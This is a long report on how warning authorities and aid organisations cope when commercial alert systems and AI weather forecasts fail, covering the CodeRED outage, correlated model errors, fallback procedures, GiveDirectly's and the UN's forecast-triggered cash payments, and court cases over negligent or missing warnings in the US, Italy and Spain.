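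Garcia's office suggested that the consultants reviewing the county's response to the fires could examine Genasys's explanation further. The consultants left out the false alert. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, county officials said this was because the review covered only two other fires and Garcia's office had already dealt with the matter. The public explanation therefore still rests on the company's own account.

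### When CodeRED failed

The state system that Los Angeles County borrowed ran on CodeRED, a platform from the company OnSolve. CodeRED failed ten months later. A criminal group said it had broken in on 1 November 2025 and encrypted files on 10 November, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Attack Disrupts Local Emergency Alert System Across US*. Authorities in at least 13 states reported disruption.

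Early on 10 November, police in Cascade County, Montana, found that they could not open OnSolve's CodeRED platform. OnSolve had not told the county about the suspension, and the county learned of it only by calling customer support. The company publicly acknowledged a problem the next day, according to KRTV's *CodeRED outage discovered before county-wide test* (2025). The county cancelled a new three-year contract one day before it began and refused OnSolve's replacement platform because nobody at the county had vetted it. The contract was worth $30,334.26 in total, according to Rowell's *County rescinds CodeRED contract due to weeklong outage* (2025), so even a full refund would cover very little of the harm from one missed evacuation.

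Some counties lost their backup along with the main system. CodeRED customers could also use the platform to send alerts through IPAWS, the federal alert system, so the federal government disconnected these customers from IPAWS as a precaution. Beltrami County in Minnesota lost both systems. In *CodeRED Decommissioned*, Muller (2025), the county's emergency manager, explains that the county could still ask the state to send phone alerts on its behalf, but this was slower, and the county had no way to call residents.

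Other places expected to keep their access to IPAWS. Kerr County's *CodeRED emergency notification system experiencing outage* names IPAWS as the Texas county's fallback. The City of Fort Worth's *Emergency Management & Communications Alert* (2025) says the city could still send alerts to phones, although the supplier had given it little information about the breach. Access presumably depended on whether an authority had another tool for reaching IPAWS. Beltrami County nominally had two channels, but one company's software controlled access to both.

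Recovery took weeks. According to South Carolina's emergency management agency (SCEMD), the replacement platform started from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so anyone who had registered since then was probably missing from the list. Weld County, Colorado, could send alerts again by 16 December, just over five weeks after the attack, according to its *Crisis24 to serve as emergency notification system for residents* (2025).

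Public platforms also fail. Early on 20 June 2026, Brazil's national civil defence platform sent false alerts of the highest level to millions of people. The agency suspected an intrusion and took the system offline, according to Correio Braziliense's *Susto na madrugada* (2026). It did not need a supplier's permission to do this, but it could not send real alerts through the platform while it was offline.

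### A translation service without a fallback

On 1 April 2025 the National Weather Service stopped translating its warnings because its contract with Lilt, an AI company, had lapsed. Lilt's software had translated them into Spanish, simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan (Eos, *Weather Alert Translations on Hold Until Further Notice*, 2025). The software had replaced manual translation, which the Weather Service considered too labour-intensive to sustain (O'Malley, *National Weather Service no longer translating products, putting non-English speakers at risk*, 2025). The agency no longer had the manual process to fall back on.

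Spanish forecasts and warnings disappeared from the agency's radio network. Emergency managers in King County, which includes Seattle, had relied on the translations to reach residents who speak little English. In *National Weather Service pauses severe weather alerts in Spanish and other languages* (Kemp, 2025), Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, a researcher who used to lead NOAA's work on translated alerts, describes a Spanish-speaking family in Kentucky who misunderstood English warnings during a 2021 tornado and thought they should shelter upstairs. An alert in Spanish sent them down just before the storm destroyed the upper floor.

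The Weather Service noticed the lapse immediately because it was a party to the contract, but a spokesman confirmed the reason and declined to say more. NOAA reinstated the contract on 24 April and expected translations to resume by 28 April. It narrowly avoided having to invite new bids, which NOAA employees told Kemp would have been required after 30 days. The service cost about a million dollars a year, a small sum for a national weather agency.

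As far as anyone has reported, the supplier did nothing wrong in this case. The same could happen with a forecast model. An agency that stops running its own model and dismisses the staff who understood it cannot restore the model or replace the staff in the week a contract expires.

### Why two AI models can miss the same flood

A second model protects an agency only if its errors differ from those of the first. Many AI weather models start from the same ECMWF analysis. If that analysis contains too little moisture over a mountain range, two models that use it may both forecast too little rain. They may also share errors from training, such as a tendency to smooth out extremes.

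Suppose each of two models misses 10% of floods. If their misses are independent, both miss the same flood 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But suppose the analysis is bad enough before 6% of floods to make both models miss. The chance that both miss is then:

P(both miss) = s + (1 − s) × q²

Here s is the chance of a bad analysis, 0.06, and q is the chance that a model misses a flood when the analysis is good. For each model to miss 10% of floods overall, q must be 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3%. The chance that both models miss the same flood is then about 6.2%. Adding the second model therefore cuts missed floods from 10 in 100 to about six, rather than to the one in 100 expected if the models' misses were independent.

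The 6% figure is hypothetical, but an agency can estimate the overlap from its own archive by counting the floods that both models missed. If each model missed 10 floods out of 100, and six of those were the same floods, the second model is a poor safeguard.

Two forecasts can share sources that are hard to see from the outside. For example, Google's flash flood model uses both ECMWF and Google DeepMind forecasts, according to Google Research's *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*. Both forecasts start from an ECMWF analysis, so an error in that analysis can reach the flood forecast through both. GloFAS, the public European flood model, is a useful check on how Google's Flood Hub turns rain into river flow, but a weaker check on whether the rain forecast is right, because GloFAS also uses ECMWF weather forecasts.

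A physics-based model that starts from the same analysis as the AI model shares its initial errors but not its training errors. A model that starts from another centre's analysis, such as NOAA's AIGFS, is more independent, though the centres use many of the same satellites and weather balloons. The Texas flood suggests that resolution matters too. A second global model would probably have made the same mistake as the first, while a detailed local model could have corrected it.

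A second warning system can help when the first underestimates an earthquake. Google's system underestimated the Türkiye earthquake, but the Earthquake Network, a separate system that also uses smartphones as sensors, gave up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking, as Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton (2024) report in *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*.

### A workable fallback

A warning authority needs a second model, a rule for late or missing data, and a manual procedure that staff have practised. The second model should run every day, not only when the first one fails. It needs its own trigger, and staff need to know how it behaves. Its forecasts should also reach the agency by a different route, because two forecasts that arrive through the same cloud account can be lost at the same time, as Beltrami County's two alert channels were.

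Small weather services may object that they cannot afford a second forecast feed. The data need not cost much, because ECMWF and NOAA publish forecasts openly, but someone has to set up the feed and keep it working. If the agency warns whenever either model reaches its trigger, it will miss fewer floods but issue more false alarms. It could instead call the duty hydrologist when the models disagree.

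The rule for missing data should say exactly when to switch. For the WeatherNext 3 forecast due at 07:45 UTC, give or take 15 minutes, an agency could adopt a timetable like this one:

| Time (UTC) | What to do if the forecast is still missing |
|---|---|
| 07:45 | Wait |
| 08:00 | The software alerts the duty forecaster |
| 08:45 | The forecaster switches to the second model and emails Google |
| 09:30 | If the second model is missing too, staff start the manual procedure |

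Until the switch, the forecaster can use the previous run, which still covers the coming days, as long as everyone knows how old it is. The software should also check files that arrive on time, because a file may contain yesterday's forecast under today's name, or its grid may have moved, as ECMWF's did for a day in May 2026. Developers can also design a flood model to keep running when one of its rainfall inputs fails, but the agency should ask for a field that shows which inputs the model used.

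Most importantly, the software must not treat missing data as a sign that there is no danger. In Los Angeles, a missing outline of the alert area led to an alert for the whole county, and staff noticed within minutes because the mistake was so public. If a flood program treats a missing forecast as zero rainfall, it sends no warning, and the agency may not notice the error until the river rises.

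The manual procedure replaces the model with observations. Staff read the gauges, phone people upstream, compare the levels with a table drawn up in advance and send a prepared message that gives the place and time. It will probably be slower than the normal process, so the agency has to measure the delay and allow for it. If the river can rise 30 centimetres an hour and the manual route takes 40 minutes longer, staff should warn at a level 20 centimetres lower than they otherwise would.

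The agency will discover that delay only by rehearsing. Once a season, it could switch off the commercial forecast on a quiet day, without notice, and have the staff on duty produce a test warning. Cascade County was preparing a test when CodeRED failed, and its sheriff said he would rather have a failure then than during an emergency.

Rehearsals also make it easier for officials to act. Kerr County named IPAWS as its fallback in November 2025, but ProPublica reports that it had sent no IPAWS alerts about the July flood. Steven Kuhr, a former head of emergency management for New York state, told ProPublica that officials are often reluctant to send alerts because colleagues have lost their jobs over disasters that never came. The procedure should therefore name someone on every shift who may issue a warning without further approval, and set the water level at which that person must issue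 it.

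## When an aid organisation pays out on a commercial forecast

Aid organisations use the same flood forecasts as warning authorities, but for them a forecast can also release money. In anticipatory action, an organisation sends cash or supplies before a disaster. It decides in advance what the trigger is, what it will do and who will pay, so that nobody has to raise funds while the river is rising. The World Bank's *Adaptive Social Protection to Support Poor and Vulnerable People* distinguishes this from early response, which is faster than ordinary aid but may arrive after the flood.

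Some schemes have two triggers. In Nepal, according to the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, a "readiness" trigger comes before an "action" trigger because flood forecasts are less reliable further in advance. An organisation can check its lists and phone numbers at the first trigger and hold back the money until the second.

The evidence for paying early is fairly good, though the two studies below did not use Google's forecasts. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2024) studied cash that reached families in Bangladesh five days before a flood peaked. The families lost fewer assets and were better off both during the flood and three months later. They were 52% less likely to go a day without eating than families that got no cash, according to a summary by CSAE, a research centre at Oxford. That comparison shows cash helped, but not how much of the benefit came from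 its timing.

In 2022, the International Rescue Committee (IRC) tested the timing of cash aid in Adamawa State, Nigeria, by randomly assigning 1,450 households to receive cash either before or after the flood. The IRC's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) reports that the early group prepared more and invested more in productive assets. But the IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners* reports that the later payment went out in early November, about two months behind schedule. By the final survey in December, the early group had had more than four months to invest its money and the late group little more than a month, which probably exaggerates the early group's advantage. Even the early cash, handed out on 27 July, came after flash floods had cut off three of the six communities.

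### GiveDirectly's payments on Google forecasts

GiveDirectly has published an account of paying out on a false alarm. In March 2023, as Cyclone Freddy approached Mozambique for the second time, Google's model predicted that rivers would rise to dangerous levels. Three days before the expected rise, GiveDirectly sent $225 each to 4,183 people in 11 villages, about $940,000 in total. Severe floods did not reach those villages but hit others nearby that GiveDirectly had not enrolled.

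The river forecast may have been right, since a river can rise as predicted without flooding a particular village. GiveDirectly points out that small differences in terrain matter and that heavy rain can flood places far from any river. GiveDirectly could also see that the cyclone would probably hit hardest much further north, but it had registered nobody there and could not move the money, a problem that a better forecast alone would not have solved.

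For its next attempt, in Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024, GiveDirectly opened registration widely and set the trigger for small areas. The consultancy JBA turned Flood Hub data into flood maps, and a community qualified when the forecast showed water over 20% of its area. All 53 target communities flooded that October, so there was no false alarm this time. GiveDirectly's *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025) states in its summary that over 4,600 people received $105 before the peak. But that total includes 1,400 people whom GiveDirectly paid three days after the peak, because it had paused payments in two wards to check identities.

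GiveDirectly also reports that recipients' weekly incomes more than doubled and that the share of households with savings rose from 7% to 56%. There was no comparison group, and recipients had received a second payment of $210 by then, so these figures are weak evidence about the value of paying before the flood.

In Bangladesh, aid organisations usually set triggers for a whole district. GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to pay individual villages before the floods of July 2024, according to *Advanced Flood Hub features for aid organizations and governments* (Diaz and Royz, 2025). Diaz and Royz, who work for Google or its charity, don't report the number of families or any results. GiveDirectly then planned a much larger randomised trial for 2026, with more than 100,000 families along the Jamuna River. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes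 four groups: cash before the flood, cash after it, a warning only, and nothing. Each payment would be about $85, triggered by a forecast that more than half of a village will flood.

This design would separate the effect of the warning from that of the money and its timing, which the Kogi pilot could not do. One farmer on a river island told Rest of World that with cash he would store food and strengthen his house, but with only a forecast he would talk to his neighbours and do what he could.

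### The UN scheme in Adamawa

The largest of these schemes to use Flood Hub in its trigger is a joint plan by the Nigerian government and the UN for floods on the Benue River. The trigger uses data from Flood Hub and GloFAS, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). The trigger was met in early September 2025 and released $7 million, of which $5 million came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) and $2 million from a fund for Nigeria. Roughly 350,000 people received aid, including more than 140,000 who received cash.

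It is hard to tell how much Google's Flood Hub forecast contributed to the decision to pay. *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025), by the UN World Food Programme (WFP), attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast that the flow at Wuroboki would reach at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days. Flood Hub may have served mainly as a second opinion. WFP paid about $135 per household and reports reaching 73,370 people, while Anticipation Hub puts the figure at over 83,500.

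The flood came as predicted, according to *Nigeria*, a summary of the review workshop by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office. The participants still asked for an early review of the plan and for triggers with several layers.

Other organisations in Adamawa use Google's forecasts to different degrees. By 2024 the IRC had included Flood Hub data in its trigger for 3,000 households. The Nigerian Red Cross also helped 3,000 households that September, but its formal trigger relied on GloFAS, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Nigerian Red Cross Society acts to protect people ahead of floods* (2024). The international Red Cross federation (IFRC) adds that the Nigerian Red Cross compared GloFAS with forecasts from the national meteorological agency, the IRC and others. The IRC was using Flood Hub that year, so Google's forecasts may have influenced the Red Cross decision without appearing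 in its plan.

### When paying early is worth the cost

Suppose it costs an organisation 50 dollars per household to act before a flood, and acting prevents 200 dollars of loss. The 200 dollars excludes losses that acting can't prevent, such as the loss of a field that the flood will ruin whether or not the family has cash.

Call the cost C, the preventable loss L and the probability of a flood p. Acting costs C whether or not the flood comes. Not acting costs L if it does come, so the expected cost is p × L. Acting is cheaper when:

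C < p × L, or p > C / L

Acting costs 50 dollars and prevents a loss of 200 dollars if a flood comes, so C / L is 25% and the organisation should act when the probability of a flood exceeds that. At 30%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 60 dollars, which is more than the cost of acting. This holds only if the model is well calibrated. If floods follow just 15% of its "30%" forecasts, the expected loss is 30 dollars, and the organisation should not pay 50 dollars to prevent it.

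Over 20 years with five floods, the original model might give four hits, one miss and three false alarms. If nobody resets the trigger, a new version might give three hits, two misses and five false alarms. The table compares both versions with three simpler cases.

| Policy over 20 years | Cost of acting | Preventable loss from missed floods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
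| Act every year | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Original model | 7 × 50 = 350 | 1 × 200 = 200 | 550 |
| New version | 8 × 50 = 400 | 2 × 200 = 400 | 800 |
| Perfect forecasts | 5 × 50 = 250 | 0 | 250 |

Perfect forecasts would save 750 dollars compared with never acting. The original model saves 450 dollars, or 60% of that, and the new version saves 200, or 27%. Because the new version still saves money, an organisation that checked only whether its programme was worthwhile would see no problem.

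The answer also depends heavily on L, the loss that early cash prevents, which is hard to measure. If L is only 100 dollars, never acting costs 500 dollars over the 20 years. Acting on the original model's forecasts costs 450 dollars and acting on the new version's costs 600, so the same model change turns a slightly useful scheme into one that is worse than never acting.

Triggers used in practice are also rarely stated as probabilities. A trigger such as "more than half the village under water" describes the size of a flood, so an organisation needs past forecasts to find out how often a flood follows. With the original model, floods followed four of seven activations, or 57%. That figure averages strong and weak forecasts, but the 25% rule applies to the weakest forecast that still releases money, so an organisation would have to look separately at the forecasts that only just crossed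 the trigger.

### Who carries each error

In the example, the donors' bill rises from 350 to 400 dollars after the model change, while the households' losses double from 200 to 400. The donors see eight payments instead of seven and five false alarms instead of three, and may well respond by demanding a stricter trigger. Suppose that leads to two hits, three misses and no false alarms. The donors then pay only 100 dollars, and every payment comes before a real flood, but the households lose 600. The total is 700 dollars, compared with 550 under the original model.

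A looser trigger could give five hits and six false alarms. The total cost would be 550 dollars, the same as with the original model, but the donors would pay all of it. The cost-loss rule treats the two outcomes as equal because it adds up dollars regardless of who loses them. An aid organisation has good reason to prefer the looser trigger, since 200 dollars matters far more to a farmer in debt than to a donor.

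Much of the money paid out in a false alarm is not wasted either. In Mozambique, 90% of the people GiveDirectly paid had been through a significant flood in the previous year, and they kept the cash. If a poor family would use $40 of the $50 equally well in a dry year, only $10 is lost and the threshold falls to 5%. At that level the programme is close to ordinary poverty relief. But budgets are limited. The $940,000 that went to dry villages could not also go to flooded ones, so people elsewhere who needed the money more bear some of the cost of a false alarm.

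Recipients who act on a false alarm can lose from it too. Context reports that a farmer in the IRC's 2022 scheme harvested his maize early and moved his barn uphill. That was sensible because the flood came. If it hadn't come, he would have had a smaller harvest, and would probably have been slower to believe the next forecast.

Paying by village costs less than paying by district, but it misses more flooded families. Suppose 20 of a district's 100 villages will flood, and each village has one household. A district trigger pays all 100 households and costs 5,000 dollars. Most of that goes to dry villages, but every flooded family gets help. A village trigger that pays 16 of the 20 flooded villages and four dry ones costs 1,000 dollars, plus 800 in losses for the four families it missed. This is much cheaper and would let the organisation help more districts. But the district trigger would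 have paid those four families, and whether a village trigger pays them depends on how accurate Google's forecast is for their village.

Google has borne some of the cost of errors, though as a donor. Its charity, Google.org, funded the Mozambique pilot, and in June 2024 it gave the IRC and GiveDirectly another $4.6 million for their work in Nigeria, according to the International Rescue Committee (2024). The grants let the charities experiment, but the charities are also evaluating a product made by their donor's parent company. GiveDirectly published the Mozambique failure anyway. An aid organisation without such a grant has to find the money for false alarms elsewhere, and Google's terms offer it little help.

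### What an organisation owes the people it leaves out

A charity usually has no legal duty to pay people if it hasn't promised them anything. In Kogi, GiveDirectly told communities that registering did not guarantee a payment. About 38,000 people registered and about 4,600 were paid. Many of the others lived outside the target area, but GiveDirectly acknowledges that leaving people without an explanation damages trust, and that a phone-based system risks excluding the poorest.

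People have a stronger moral claim on an aid organisation once it has enrolled them. A family that expects cash before a flood may put off borrowing money or selling a goat. If the trigger fails, the family is worse off than if it had never heard of the scheme. The organisation should therefore explain in advance what will trigger payment and what could go wrong, and tell people promptly if it pauses payments. Villagers in Numan, also in Adamawa, asked for this kind of notice during consultations on a plan by Oxfam and the Nigerian charity CRUDAN. Welthungerhilfe's *Anticipatory Action Plan (AAP) for Riverine Flood* (2025) records that the partners also adjusted the trigger levels to fit the villagers' experience of past floods.

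People outside the scheme have a weaker claim to payment than those enrolled, but they can reasonably expect the organisation to share what it knows. If it sees a severe flood forecast for villages it has not enrolled, it can pass the forecast to the national authority with almost no effort.

Communities also need somewhere to complain. The review of the 2025 activation in Adamawa called for one central system for community feedback, which suggests that complaints had been going to separate organisations. Such a system would also collect reports of floods that the forecast missed on rivers without gauges. Its staff could correct registration errors themselves but would have to refer suspected model errors to Google.

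### Working with the national authority

In the larger schemes, the government has a say before any money is paid out. A team chaired by the Nigerian government designed the Adamawa trigger with UN specialists (Katch, 2026, *From Pilot to Policy*). When the forecasts crossed it, the national hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed them (Anticipation Hub, 2025). In Mozambique's cyclone scheme, the UN monitors the forecasts and alerts the government, which decides whether to activate the plan.

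A national agency, like a second model, is a weaker check if it shares sources with the first forecast. An earlier UN trigger in Bangladesh combined GloFAS with the national flood centre's forecast, but according to an analysis published by Anticipation Hub, the centre consulted GloFAS for trends. GiveDirectly planned to check Google's forecasts against the national river gauges in its 2026 trial.

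That trial also shows how an aid organisation can warn people before the official forecaster does. Rest of World reports that Bangladesh's flood centre predicts river levels three days ahead, while GiveDirectly planned to warn farmers four days ahead. The extra day helps farmers who have cattle to move. But if the centre then predicts no flood, they have two conflicting messages, and the charity's message came with money. An organisation can reduce this risk by agreeing the wording with the official forecaster beforehand and describing its payment as a precaution.

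Some schemes do not depend on a commercial supplier. The plan for Numan relies on national data: a seasonal rainfall forecast, then a river level above four metres together with news that an upstream dam is opening. In January 2026, Niger's government and its partners released $5 million based on measured water levels in Niamey, according to *Niger activates its anticipatory action framework as flood risks rise* (Larsen, 2026). Triggers based on measured levels are unaffected by a company's model updates, but they usually give less notice.

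### Money for the floods a trigger misses

A scheme can also fail people because it is too small. The Adamawa plan covered four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region. WFP warned that it had no contingency funds or food stocks for worse flooding. Its early payments had worked as intended, but almost everyone outside those four areas depended on whatever ordinary aid was available.

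A reserve for late payments would reduce households' losses when the model misses a flood. Suppose 50 dollars paid after a flood still prevents 80 of the 200 dollars of loss. With the new version of the model in the example, two misses would then cost the households 240 dollars instead of 400, and the donors would pay another 100. The total would fall only slightly, from 800 to 740 dollars, but a good part of the risk would move from the households to the donors. GiveDirectly did something similar in Mozambique, where it paid about 3,600 additional families one month after the predicted flood.

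Some backup money already exists. In July 2026, IFRC planned an operation in 16 local government areas of Nigeria, chosen because other early-action schemes left gaps there. Nigeria's government has pledged $113 million to extend its own plan to the whole country, with $2 million for each state. The Adamawa review also recommended funds that last several years and carry over when no flood comes. With annual budgets, officials may lose any money left unspent by December, which gives them a reason to pay out on a weak forecast late in the season. Doing so leaves the fund empty if the next forecast is right.

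## When a government is liable for a wrong or missing warning

Unlike an aid organisation, which can choose whom it promises to help, a warning authority is legally responsible for warning everyone in its area. Yet in the United States, people who lose relatives or homes after a bad warning rarely get compensation from it. Klein's *Someone to Blame* (2003) reports that Ronald Standler, a lawyer and physicist, analysed every reported case about negligent weather forecasts and found that the plaintiffs had lost nearly all of them. In most cases against the federal government, the courts rejected the claim without deciding whether the forecaster had been careless.

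### Sovereign immunity

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a government without its consent. The US government gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act lets people claim damages if a federal employee's negligence injures them or damages their property and a private person would be liable in the same circumstances.

Congress kept several exceptions. The most important one for forecasts covers "discretionary functions", which are agency decisions that Congress did not want courts to second-guess, such as how many weather buoys to buy. It applies even if an official abused that discretion. Another exception covers misrepresentation, and some courts have treated a wrong forecast as a form of it.

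The Act also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so a Jamaican family could not have sued under it if a bad forecast from the National Hurricane Center had led to a failed warning before Hurricane Melissa. The Act covers negligence by federal employees, not contractors. If Google made a mistake in training WeatherNext, victims suing the government would still have to show that agency staff had been negligent, for example in how they used the model. States and counties have their own immunity laws, so California law would govern a claim over Los Angeles County's false evacuation alert.

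### The lighthouse case

On 1 October 1951 the tug Navajo ran aground on Chandeleur Island, near the mouth of the Mississippi, while towing a barge of fertiliser. Seawater did $62,659.70 of damage to the cargo. The companies involved said that the island's lighthouse had gone dark because the Coast Guard had neglected it. They said a petty officer had failed to examine some exposed connections on 7 September, and that nobody had checked the light since or warned ships that it was out.

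In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (Frankfurter, 1955), the government argued that it could not be liable because private companies do not run lighthouses. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Frankfurter wrote for the majority that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it had done so and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, to notice if it failed, and to repair it or warn sailors. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the Coast Guard had been negligent.

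That reasoning seems to fit weather warnings well, since people rely on those too. But the government had conceded that the discretionary exception did not apply to the lighthouse, so the Court did not have to decide the exception's scope. The scope became the central issue when fishermen's families sued over a storm.

### The fishermen and the broken buoy

On 21 November 1980 two lobster boats, the Fairwind and the Sea Fever, left Hyannis, Massachusetts, for Georges Bank, about 100 miles offshore. The National Weather Service had forecast good weather. The next day the boats met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of up to 60 feet. The Fairwind sank and three of its crew died. A wave swept a fourth man, Gary Brown, off the Sea Fever.

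The families of three of the men blamed a weather buoy on Georges Bank. Its wind readings had been unreliable since early September, and the government had stopped passing them to forecasters. Two possible replacements had drifted away. The agency in charge recovered one and planned to install it in January, but the other was lost. The agency had not told fishermen about the missing wind readings.

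In *Brown v. United States*, Judge Tauro (1984) ruled for the families. He found that the Weather Service had encouraged fishermen to rely on its forecasts and therefore had to maintain the system behind them. He did not treat the wrong forecast as negligent in itself. The buoy project's manager admitted that he had never asked whether anyone was available to repair the buoy. An expert testified that forecasters had placed the storm's centre 90 to 150 miles from its true position, and that with the buoy's data they would have issued a storm warning by 10:39 that evening. The Sea Fever's captain said he would have turned back if they had.

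Tauro rejected the government's claim of immunity. He reasoned that setting up a forecasting system might involve policy, but "the time for policy judgments was past" once mariners had come to rely on it. He awarded the families $1.25 million.

In 1986 the federal appeals court for New England, the First Circuit, overturned the ruling, and the families received nothing. Aldrich (1986), in *Honour Brown, et al., v. United States of America*, objected that Tauro's argument "proves too much". People rely on every public service, so if reliance were enough to create a duty of care, the discretionary exception would protect almost nothing. The government can decide whether to offer forecasts and how much to spend on them.

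Aldrich distinguished the buoy from the lighthouse. The Coast Guard had misled sailors and created a danger by listing the lighthouse as working. The Weather Service had not created the storm or told anyone that the buoy's wind sensor was working. The fishermen had relied on a forecast, and the buoy was only one of its sources. Aldrich reasoned that if a court could examine the buoy, it could also examine whether the agency needed "more advanced computers" or had made mistakes in processing the data. He held that the exception covers all of these, and that the agency's policy of not announcing changes to its forecasting system was also a protected choice.

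The neglect of the buoy was in one respect worse than the neglect of the lighthouse, because the government had known about the faulty wind sensor for two and a half months, whereas the Coast Guard had allegedly failed to notice that its light was out. Aldrich's distinction makes more sense as a point about causes. A dark lighthouse misleads a sailor directly, but a forecaster combines many sources, so it is hard to show which one caused an error. Raymond Pettine, the second judge to write an opinion, relied on this point. This argument would be weaker if an agency took its forecast from a single commercial model, because an error in the model would then be an error in the forecast.

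The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so *Brown* binds only the federal courts in the First Circuit. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court confirmed the two-part test that courts now use, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lewis v. United States* notes. A court first asks whether a statute, regulation or policy required the official to take a specific action. If so, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court asks whether it was the kind of choice that could rest on social, economic or political considerations. The exception does not cover careless driving on government business, for example, because the choices a driver makes are not policy choices.

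### Criminal trials after the L'Aquila earthquake

In Italy and Spain, the best-known cases over failed warnings are criminal prosecutions of individuals, not claims against the state. They depend on what each person knew, said and had the power to do.

By late March 2009, people in the Italian city of L'Aquila had felt small tremors for months. On 31 March, the government's expert advisory commission on major risks met there. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection agency, told a television reporter that there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

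The prosecutors accused the experts of assessing the risk superficially and falsely reassuring residents, not of failing to predict the earthquake. By local custom, many families went outside after a strong tremor. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because of what officials had said.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in 2014, judging their assessment by the science of the time. It attributed the reassurance to De Bernardinis and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the acquittals and the reduced sentence in November 2015.

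The only conviction upheld was therefore for telling the public something the science did not support. An official could make the same mistake with an AI forecast. If 10 of 100 ensemble members show a town flooding, a 10% risk, and the official says on the radio that the model predicts no flood, the false assurance comes from the official and not from the company that built the model.

### Valencia: an alert that came too late

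Spain's regions are responsible for managing emergencies. According to Ara's *The DANA judge*, the Valencian government sent an alert to people's phones at 8:11 p.m. on 29 October 2024, when floods had already reached many towns. *Dos años de la DANA* (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026) puts the death toll at 233, while other accounts give 230 or 231.

Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, a judge in the flooded town of Catarroja, is investigating Salomé Pradas, the former regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her former deputy, for negligent homicide. In the judge's view, officials had ignored, misunderstood or failed to act on the information they had. She said early on that the problem did not lie in "the absence of information", Reuters reported. In October 2026 she wrote that there were "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented deaths in La Torre, a district of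 Valencia. She also faulted how they had worded the alert and their knowledge of their own powers, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (2026).

She also wanted to investigate Carlos Mazón, the regional president, who had spent several hours of that day at lunch with a journalist. As a member of the regional parliament, he can face charges only in the region's High Court. Spain in English's *Valencia court rejects trial for ex-regional leader over devastating 2024 floods* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the High Court refused to investigate him because the law gives a regional president no specific duties in an emergency. The court later dismissed appeals against that decision, according to Diari Valencia's *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*.

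Mazón's lawyer denies that the late alert caused the deaths and says any responsibility would fall on Pradas (Ara, *The role of Carlos Mazón on 29-O*, 2026). By late October 2026, the case filled 71 volumes and the court had taken 690 statements. Nobody had stood trial, and several lawyers doubted the investigation would end before April 2027 (Pellicer Terol, *La macrocausa por la DANA en Valencia alcanza 71 tomos*, 2026).

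If the judge is right, a better forecast would not have helped much, because the officials already had enough information to act. An official who received a reassuring forecast from an AI model would be harder to prosecute, because they could say that the danger was not foreseeable. That defence would be much weaker if river gauges or emergency calls showed that the model was wrong and the official kept relying on it.

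Spanish law also lets victims seek compensation without proving anyone's guilt. Under Law 40/2015, people can claim from a public administration for harm caused by public services, even when those services worked normally. The law excludes force majeure and harm that nobody could have foreseen or avoided with the scientific knowledge of the time. In a case about a commercial model, the administration might argue that no available model predicted the flood, and victims could respond by identifying one that did.

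### Four ways to go wrong with a commercial model

No court appears to have ruled on a public warning that depended on a commercial AI model. But the American cases suggest how a court might treat four kinds of conduct by a federal agency.

A claim that the agency should never have adopted the model would almost certainly fail. Choosing between WeatherNext and a physics-based model is a discretionary decision about cost, accuracy and staffing, much like the choice of computers that Aldrich mentioned. In its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* in the buoy case, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that deciding whether the available data are good enough for a forecast is also discretionary. On that view, even adopting a model after very little testing would be protected, unless a rule required more testing.

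Using data from outside the agency does not seem to change this. In 2003 the First Circuit heard a claim from Limar Shipping, whose tanker had run aground in Boston Harbor, causing about $800,000 in damage. The company blamed a NOAA chart that gave the wrong depth. NOAA had drawn the chart partly from surveys by the Army Corps of Engineers, and no regulation required those surveys to meet NOAA's stricter standards, according to Quimbee's *Limar Shipping v. United States*. The court, in an opinion by Torruella (2003), held that the exception protected the government. NOAA and the Corps are both public bodies, so the case does not settle whether the exception applies when the data come from a company.

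If an agency had kept using WeatherNext 2 through the summer of 2026 without any checks, despite Google's warning that the model might have lost accuracy, it would probably be immune under *Brown*. The government was immune in that case even though it knew the buoy was faulty.

A court elsewhere might disagree. In *Whisnant v. United States* (2005), the appeals court for the western states let a man sue the government over toxic mould in a shop at a naval base. It held that the government could choose how to run the shop, but that ignoring a known danger there was not a policy decision. It also said scientific and professional judgments about safety are rarely matters of policy. A flood victim could argue that checking a faulty model is that kind of judgment.

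The agency would have a weaker defence if it had misstated a fact, for example by labelling yesterday's forecast as today's on its website. That would resemble officially listing a broken lighthouse as working. The government would probably argue that this is misrepresentation, for which a separate exception protects it from liability. Tauro rejected that defence in the buoy case because the families were complaining about poor maintenance, not the wording of the forecast. The appeals court did not need to decide the point.

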